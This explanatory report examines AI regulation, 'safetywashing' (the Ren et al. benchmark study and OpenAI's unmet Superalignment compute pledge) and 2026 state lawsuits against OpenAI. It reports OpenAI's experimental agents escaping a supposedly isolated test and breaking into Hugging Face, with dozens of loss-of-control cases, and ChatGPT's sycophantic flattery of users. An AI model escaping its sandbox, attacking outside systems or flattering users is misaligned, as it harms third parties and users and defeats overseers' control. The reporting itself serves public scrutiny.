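If the critics are right about regulation, companies will support rules for hypothetical models and oppose rules for products on sale. Anthropic's record fits the first half of that prediction. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour regulating AI. Anthropic said it wanted rules that included targeted ones on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nothing suggests that it fought a law on children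 and chatbots, but such a law would have little effect on its business, because it bars minors and sells mainly to businesses.

Other companies resisted rules of both kinds. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. On SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal or European arrangements, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill outright. Technology trade groups lobbied against AB 1064. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's bill on catastrophic risk. Companies that wanted such laws as a distraction from present harms would have had no reason to target him.

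OpenAI's conduct on children's safety changed when a tougher law looked possible. After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on children and chatbots, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. They merged the two in January 2026. The bargaining was about rules for a product already on sale, and fear of superintelligence played no part in it. Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI was trying to shape a rule it could no longer avoid, as companies in every industry do.

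New York passed its chatbot law before its frontier AI law. Since November 2025, the chatbot law has required companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the frontier AI law in December 2025. The state finalised it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

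In Washington, measures against present harms have fared better than measures against catastrophe. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Earlier that year he had revoked Biden's order, and with it the requirement to report safety tests. In December he told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with an exception for the states' protections for children but none for their laws on catastrophic risk.

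The text of a law doesn't show how well officials enforce it, and SB 243 is too new to judge. But from July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

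## Safetywashing: research and pledges used as reputation

California will require a count of crisis referrals, but most other evidence that an AI company is careful is voluntary. The company decides when to publish research, test scores and promises, and how to describe them. Critics say labs use this material to look more careful than they are, a practice they call safetywashing.

### Where the word came from

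Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in 2022, on an online forum about keeping advanced AI under human control. He began with the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to the book where he found the story, Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions advertising them, a practice environmentalists call greenwashing. Scholl expected the same to happen in AI, because as alignment research attracted more money and talent, more people would want to pass their own projects off as part of it. His example was a start-up that was training AI to operate other software and presented this as the safest route to general intelligence. He suspected that the project made things worse, though he admitted he knew of it only from the company's website.

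A reader replied that people in AI ethics had already used the term in 2018. This is plausible, but the reader was recalling conversations on Twitter and perhaps Slack and gave no examples. Both communities therefore have some claim to the word, though they can use it to criticize nearly opposite things. People in AI ethics can apply it to papers on superintelligence, and people in AI safety can apply it to training models to be polite.

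Another writer on catastrophic risk soon described how a company might safetywash. It could pick whichever idea of safety suited it, or say "safety" when it meant good manners. It could also set up a safety team, tell journalists about it and give it little power. People worried about catastrophe had particular reason to fear that last tactic, since some of them worked at the labs or had helped found them. One complained that their community had been "far too placated" by such teams at companies racing to build AGI.

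The best objection to the term "safetywashing" came from a reader who thought people would use it to attack anyone with a different view of safety. Outsiders can measure an oil company's emissions, but people disagree about how to make AI safe. It would be unfair to accuse a researcher of pretending if she finds extinction far-fetched and works on biased software to make AI safer.

Judging an accusation of safetywashing requires some kind of measurement. In the discussion of Scholl's post, colleagues of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of extinction. A sceptic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. Two years later, Hendrycks and his colleagues tried a measure that was harder to fudge.

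### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks, measure anything apart from how capable a model is. Several of the researchers, including Hendrycks, work at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, so they were examining their own field.

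Companies train larger models on more data because larger models sell. If a safety score goes up whenever they do this, a company can release its next model and present the higher score as progress on safety, even if it did nothing beyond what it would have done to increase sales.

To test for this, Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for general ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary benchmarks, which included mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. That gave them a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because its scores happened to be more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights (of a fixed overall size) that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much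 as possible. If PC₁ is that set of weights, then

capabilities score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across all 12 benchmarks, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 4.85, and a very small model from the Chinese Qwen family scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then gave the same models the safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 40 per cent low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent, and the ability benchmarks correlated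 with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. They repeated the comparison using the computing power used to train each model, where they knew or could estimate it, and mostly got similar results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (researchers use it to study how to supervise very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
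| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people have written to get past refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

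About half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability or training compute. A company can raise its score on the first four in the table by building a bigger model. Ability did not explain most of the scores for bias or jailbreak resistance, and scores for sycophancy and weapons knowledge got worse as models became more capable.

Calibration, or how well a model knows its own limits, shows how the confusion can arise. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model states a confidence *c* and is right a proportion *p* of the time when it does so, its score is the average of

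(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score adds two terms, and only the first measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model says it is 70 per cent sure and is right 70 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Another says it is 80 per cent sure and is right 95 per cent of the time. It is underconfident but gets a better score, because lower is better and it scores 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that keeps only the first term.

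Ren and colleagues also identify what looks like a case of safetywashing by a large developer. A bias test called BBQ asks some questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. As a control, it also asks versions whose text does contain the answer. Models' ability correlates at −37.3 per cent with their scores on the ambiguous questions and at 76.8 per cent with their scores on the control questions. Google DeepMind had reported higher scores on the control questions as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had made the purpose of those questions clear.

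They call this a mistake, and say more generally that people can pass off gains in ability as gains in safety "intentionally or not". They suggest this happens because the field tends to accept anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, companies want to look responsible when the public or regulators are watching, and researchers want grants. They don't count cases, so the paper is good evidence that a company could easily mislead people this way, but weak evidence about how often companies do so on purpose.

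A score that rises with ability can still reflect a real improvement. If a stronger model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients who ask it about drugs are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that stronger models will probably improve some safety properties, and conclude that safety researchers should work on the problems that remain. They add that total risk need not fall, since a stronger model also knows more about weapons. The correlations are also measured across different models, so if a company applies a new technique to one model and its TruthfulQA score goes up, the technique may be the cause. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a score becomes popular.

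The sycophancy result matters most for consumer products. It suggests that a company can't assume its next, more capable model will flatter people less. But the benchmark measures something narrower than the flattery that appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure may be different now. The high correlation for preferred answers is also a concern. Users in OpenAI's trials liked that update, so it might well have raised a score based on what people prefer, and so counted as progress in alignment.

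The paper did not test anything like emotional reliance. OpenAI's own scores for handling emotional reliance nearly doubled in October 2025. Those scores are open to other doubts, but the increase probably doesn't just reflect greater general capability, because the low-scoring model was already a strong one.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

Promises are harder to test with correlations, but one of OpenAI's included a number. On 5 July 2023, about five weeks after the statement on extinction, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would have four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The announcement warned of human extinction and admitted that OpenAI had no way to stop a superintelligent system from going rogue. OpenAI committed 20 per cent of "the compute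 we've secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years. Compute means computing power, which is scarce at AI companies because researchers need it for experiments and the products need it to answer users.

OpenAI said this work was in addition to its efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with other risks, including "addiction and overreliance". It had therefore identified the kind of harm the widower suffered by the summer of 2023. But it gave no figure for those other efforts, and it did not add emotional reliance to its standard tests until more than two years later.

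The team was gone ten months after the announcement. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything near 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI revised its compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely rejected this team's requests. The team of about 25 published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

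Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said this left the team without its only member influential enough to argue for its share. But one person said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI may well have meant its July promise if the power struggle caused the shortage, but that is harder to believe if the shortage began in the team's first weeks.

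Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by urging OpenAI's employees to act with a seriousness that matched what they were building, and that the company was folding the team into its wider research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

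Leike's complaint about "shiny products" sounds like the consumer critics', but he was defending research on superintelligence, the kind of work many of them distrust. In his account, product launches took priority over that research. At OpenAI, at least, fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to have taken much away from the chatbot business, which counts against the claim that it takes attention away from other harms. His account supports the claim about reputation, because OpenAI had publicly announced the research and then, by these accounts, denied it resources.

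According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative reportedly answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

Even 1 or 2 per cent might not break the promise as OpenAI worded it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate its share. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, or 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and nearly everything in the last. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date". If a company's total compute then grows tenfold, a fifth of its old stock is only 2 per cent of the new total, which most people who heard "20 per cent" in 2023 probably didn't work out.

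### What OpenAI said in reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop" much more than theory about future systems. A company can reasonably prefer that approach, and OpenAI has since made the same idea, learning from releases, part of its general account of safety.

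In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what steps it was taking to meet its pledge to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing to safety research. If it was not going to meet the pledge, they asked what percentage it did dedicate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 per cent to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). By saying it would keep the promise, the company avoided the question about the actual percentage.

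Kwon also wrote in the letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman likewise promised at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july", in a post of 1 August that NDTV reproduces.

OpenAI's 2024 account of its 2023 announcement was partly right. The announcement did expect many teams to contribute, so people who say the Superalignment team was owed the full 20 per cent of compute are overstating the promise. But it committed that compute to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the safety of ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count the computing behind its moderation filters, so a good deal of ordinary product work might satisfy a promise originally made about superintelligence.

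A consumer advocate might even welcome that, because compute spent on long conversations would have helped the widower more than compute spent on controlling a future superintelligence. But a total for "safety" doesn't show how much went to either.

Other employees may have kept quiet because of their contracts. OpenAI had required people who left to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or even to mention that the agreements existed, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. When the news site Vox reported this in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the clause, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and had never enforced it. The company later told the senators that it would not hold current or former staff to such terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Even if never enforced, the clause would make a former employee with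 most of his savings in OpenAI shares think hard before criticising the company. The silence of former staff before the spring of 2024 is therefore weak evidence about conditions inside OpenAI.

### Steven Adler asks for proof

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, has criticized both the race towards AGI and the testing of ChatGPT. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that when Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left, he called the race a "very risky gamble". His best-known criticisms since then have been about ChatGPT. After an update that spring made ChatGPT flatter users, he wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI had not run the right tests and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. He also wondered what those tests would have shown, and whether the problem had gone away.

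That August, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted products that would "juice growth or revenue" but clash with its long-term mission. Asked for an example, he said the company hadn't yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for age-verified adults. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that rivals, including xAI, already offered more explicit chatbots. Text erotica is not an avatar, so Altman hadn't strictly contradicted himself, but the restraint he had cited as a sign of good character did not last long.

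Altman also said the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" with new tools. Adler replied in a *New York Times* essay, which Tangermann summarises in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. While leading product safety, Adler had seen signs that some users became intensely attached to chatbots. He did not object to erotica itself, but he thought sexual conversations would be risky for people who were already struggling. He wrote "Prove it," asking for evidence that the company had dealt with the problem.

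OpenAI had just published its estimates of how many users were in distress, along with its new test scores. Adler called the estimates a "great first step" but pointed out that they came with no figures for earlier months. The test scores gave Altman's claim some support, but they don't show whether fewer users were in distress. Showing that would require, at least, estimates made the same way before and after the change.

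Georgetown Law (2025) added that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or promised to update the figures regularly, and that the company had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It also questioned how independent the company's clinical advisers were. The technology newsletter Platformer was less critical, giving OpenAI credit for publishing the research at all and hoping for new data within six months or a year that would show whether the harms had become less common. Punishing a company for releasing bad news about itself would discourage it from doing so again.

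Adler blamed competition for much of this. He suggested that the companies may need to slow down until better safety methods exist, and argued that firms that want the public's trust with far more powerful systems must first show they can manage today's risks. This argument links the two sets of worries more convincingly than most of the 2023 arguments did, because a company's conduct over ChatGPT becomes evidence about its later conduct. That evidence is imperfect, since a company might be careless about flattery but strict about weapons, as OpenAI's release gates suggest it was. Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* used the essay to call for laws instead of voluntary promises.

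### Telling pretence from failure

Outsiders rarely learn what executives intended, but they can see whether a company said in advance how to judge if it had kept a promise, and what it did when it fell short. The Superalignment pledge does badly on both counts. Nobody defined the promised share of computing power, the news of the shortfall came from anonymous staff, and when senators asked, OpenAI described the promise more broadly than it had at first. Everyone involved may have been sincere in July 2023, but OpenAI was still claiming credit for the pledge in August 2024, and by then calling it safetywashing seems fair.

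The flattering update looks more like an honest failure, since OpenAI published its own account of what went wrong within about a week. A cynic can answer that the company had little to gain by keeping quiet, because millions of users had already noticed the flattery.

Anthropic's decision to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy lies somewhere between these. The company published the new text, so anyone could compare it with the old, and it stopped claiming the old promise after dropping it. But the old promise had helped its reputation for more than two years, and some people may have taken jobs there because of it.

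A company can benefit from a safety measure it adopted in good faith. Scholl's own example was the hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels, which saves the hotel money and probably helps the environment a little. The experiments that OpenAI's Superalignment team managed to publish were real research, whatever they did for the company's image.

The link between safety research and pledges and injured users is weaker than critics tend to suggest. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was largely a job advertisement for machine-learning experts who could have worked elsewhere, and few parents can have read it. It may have reached them indirectly, through journalists or legislators who thought well of the company. But at least five senators became more suspicious because the specific number in the announcement gave them something to ask about. Other companies may respond by leaving numbers out of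 their promises, which would leave no way to show that they broke them.

The four-year period for OpenAI's 20 per cent compute pledge ends in July 2027. Unless OpenAI publishes how it counts the 20 per cent, people outside the company won't be able to tell whether it kept its word.

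## Lawsuits that treat safety claims as consumer deception

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the subpoena covered advertising, user retention, health data, minors, older people and sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

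Florida had sued eleven days earlier, and at least eleven other states had sued by the end of November. Most of them accuse OpenAI of breaking deceptive-practices law, which forbids misleading statements or omissions in selling a product. Critics had complained since 2023 that safety talk makes people trust chatbots too much, and the states now argue that some of that talk was illegal. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

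### What a state has to prove

State laws vary, but many follow the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. In a 1983 policy statement, the Commission said it would find a practice deceptive if three things were true:

- The seller made a representation, or left out something that customers needed to know.
- The representation or omission would probably mislead a customer who was acting reasonably.
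- The point was material, meaning that it would probably affect whether someone bought or used the product.

The Commission presumes that explicit claims are material and usually treats safety claims as material too. If a seller addresses a particular group, such as children, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

Suppose a company promises on its chatbot's help page to alert parents if their child talks about suicide, but doesn't mention that alerts start only three hours after the parent signs up. The promise is a representation, and leaving out the delay is an omission. A reasonable parent would assume that the alerts worked immediately and would care that they didn't.

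Florida's courts use a similar test, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. The state therefore doesn't have to find a particular parent who was fooled or prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive. OpenAI could lose even if its executives sincerely believe everything they say about safety. Intent matters more for the penalty, which can be up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

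### Florida's complaint

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. His *Complaint* (2026) opens with "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he accuses the company of suppressing internal warnings while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

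The first statement Florida presents as marketing is OpenAI's definition of safety, along with the claim that safety is core to its mission. The state also quotes an OpenAI LinkedIn post, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Most of the other examples are about what ChatGPT can do. In one advertisement it helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and in another it helps a family tamale business with pricing and staff problems. Other posts encourage people to use it to manage their health. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

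Florida disputes the claim about teenagers, saying that ChatGPT's free version has no age check and that parental controls work only if a family links its accounts. It cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl. It also cites the deaths of Adam Raine and other users, and the chats of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

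To dispute the advertisements about ability, Florida cites lawyers whom courts fined after ChatGPT invented cases for them. It also cites a study in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves did no better than people who didn't. Two users in the study described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the AI told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

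Florida's complaint overstates some of this evidence. Several of the studies combined results for ChatGPT and other chatbots, including one that found errors in about 45 per cent of answers about the news. Florida also cites the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, which did not settle whether heavy use causes loneliness. And it calls sycophancy a feature designed to draw people into longer conversations, whereas OpenAI described the flattery of April 2025 as a training mistake and withdrew the update within days. Florida would have to give a jury reason to doubt OpenAI's account.

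The complaint's allegations about testing are more damaging. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and let Altman overrule safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had already published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, so if the allegation is true, the company rushed the checks it had advertised. But the deception count doesn't quote the statement about testing that Florida considers false.

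Florida also cites OpenAI's pledge to devote 20 per cent of computing power to safety. It wrongly dates the pledge to 2022, although OpenAI made it in July 2023, and wrongly describes it as a share of all the company's computing power instead of the amount secured by then.

Florida also treats OpenAI's warnings about catastrophe as an admission, though critics had said that such warnings make a company look responsible. In its claim that ChatGPT's design is defective, the state argues that OpenAI and Altman knew the product could do harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity", and released it anyway. This stretches what Altman said, since his warnings were mostly about far more powerful systems than ChatGPT.

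The complaint has ten counts:

| Count | Legal claim | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | OpenAI sold a dangerous product without enough testing, warnings or age checks |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | It gave users, including children, take-it-or-leave-it terms and misled them about safety |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | It gave false assurances about safety, ability and testing, and kept quiet about dangers |
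| 4 | Unfair practices involving children's data | It collected data from children under 13 without verifiable consent from parents |
| 5 | Negligence | It was careless in design, testing and warnings |
| 6 | Gross negligence | It ignored its own scientists, and Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough review |
| 7 | Defective design | ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect, and safer designs were feasible |
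| 8 | Failure to warn | OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or that teenagers might become addicted |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI only | It presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it was not |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Its conduct harms public health across the state |

Counts 3 and 9 depend most directly on what OpenAI told the public. Most of the others could succeed even if the company had never used the word "safety". Count 9 is the harder of the two to prove, because fraud ordinarily requires showing that the speaker knew a statement was false and that someone relied on it. Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's claims, but it doesn't name a parent who read the LinkedIn post and then let a child use ChatGPT.

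### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight suits are therefore not separate sources of evidence for the allegation they share. The same caution applies to Texas, which sued under its own deceptive-practices law that month. Its press release, which The Post Newspaper reprinted as *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), repeats Florida's list of harms almost word for word.

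The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say the company put up a façade of safety, partly through its nonprofit status, its pledge of computing power and its app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings. Some of these probably matter much more to customers than others.

The age rating is the states' best example. Parents see it when they decide whether a child may install the app, and a reasonable parent would probably take "12+" to mean that a 12-year-old could use it safely. The rating is also hard to defend because OpenAI's own terms set the minimum age at 13. The company can answer that such ratings describe the kind of content an app contains and have never guaranteed how a conversation will go.

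The role of OpenAI's nonprofit status is harder to assess. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the limits on investors' profits, though a nonprofit foundation remains part of the company. Some people may have trusted ChatGPT more because they thought a charity ran it, but that is a guess without evidence from users.

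OpenAI's pledge of computing power is the weakest example because it concerned the control of superintelligent systems, and few people choosing a chatbot for homework help would have known about it. OpenAI may well have broken its promise to its own researchers without deceiving any customers in the legal sense.

At the attorneys general's press conference, Iowa's Brenna Bird quoted Altman as telling *Politico* that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that she replied, "we refuse to accept that." Altman's remark may anger a jury, but it doesn't help much to prove deception, because he was publicly acknowledging that bad things will happen.

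Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states sued because Congress was taking too long. He said its members had introduced more than 150 AI bills, most of which had never reached a committee vote, while AI companies policed themselves badly. The states are therefore using general laws against dishonest selling to do what Kobach would otherwise expect a federal AI law to do.

### Agents that escaped their tests

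Florida filed its complaint in June, before OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July. State officials soon treated the break-in as a consumer matter too. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states and described the break-in as a failure to ensure the safety of OpenAI's products. In the letter, Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the states complain that OpenAI never confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. They demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it could control them, according to Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama is investigating whether the incident violated its Deceptive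 Trade Practices Act.

The October suits cover both subjects. They describe suicides and bad medical advice, then raise the danger of agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes, citing what OpenAI has admitted about Hugging Face. Iowa also brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, so a judge could dismiss its claims about children and keep the one about agents, or the reverse.

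The states' requests are just as mixed, covering both child safety and concerns about superintelligence. They want changes to how ChatGPT deals with young people, along with civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values.

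Florida widened its own case in the same way. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida, stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had asked governments to "tie them to the mast", and that Florida was answering their "cry for help". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments had an important role in setting safety standards.

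California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is almost entirely about the company's AI agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office alleges that the company assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. The larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

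The claim that OpenAI constantly oversees its tests is much easier to check than the claim that safety is core to its mission, so California may find it easier than Florida to prove that a claim was false. It may have more trouble showing that the claim mattered to customers, since the victim of the attack was another AI company, and people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks may never have wondered how OpenAI isolates its experiments. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which doesn't require proof that customers were misled.

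OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it published a technical report on the incident, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

### Oregon's $2 billion claim

Oregon sued the day after California. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is for children, selling a product with serious safety problems that it did not disclose, and using unfair tactics to market it to children and teenagers. The state also accuses OpenAI of negligence, public nuisance and unjust enrichment, which means keeping money it should in fairness return.

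Oregon's lawsuit also covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August as a safer product. Oregon says OpenAI responded to reports of danger by pushing further into the youth market, and it cites the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests as evidence that the safeguards fall short. Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* reports that the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of both ChatGPT and the teen version. A company that advertises a safeguard therefore takes on a legal risk that a company with no safeguard avoids, at least under consumer deception law. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the safeguard, as California did with its rule on procedures for suicidal users.

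Oregon also quotes Altman saying that people "rely on ChatGPT too much" and that young people's dependence on it "feels really bad to me". The remark is good evidence that he knew about the risk. Critics have asked for this kind of candour, but lawyers may now advise other executives to avoid it.

Oregon is asking for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), a partisan source, reports, citing the television station KATU, that the sum depends on how many Oregon children use or could use ChatGPT. If so, a child would add to the total without having used ChatGPT or been harmed by it. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rayfield told an interviewer that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. He said it arose from incidents elsewhere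 in the country and from worry that technology was outpacing consumer protection.

### OpenAI's defences and the weak points in the case

In public, OpenAI has answered the states mainly by listing its safeguards. After the October suits, a spokesman said the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system could be perfect. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that 90 per cent of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or getting things done. Even if that figure is right, it does not cover the other 10 per cent, the users the states are worried about.

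OpenAI's legal arguments are easier to see in the suits that victims and their families brought over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot can't be liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

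If judges accept that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's counts on defective design and failure to warn could fail, because both rely on product liability. The deception count would survive, since Florida's act covers the advertising of "any good or service". The deception theory appeals to attorneys general in large part because they don't have to settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

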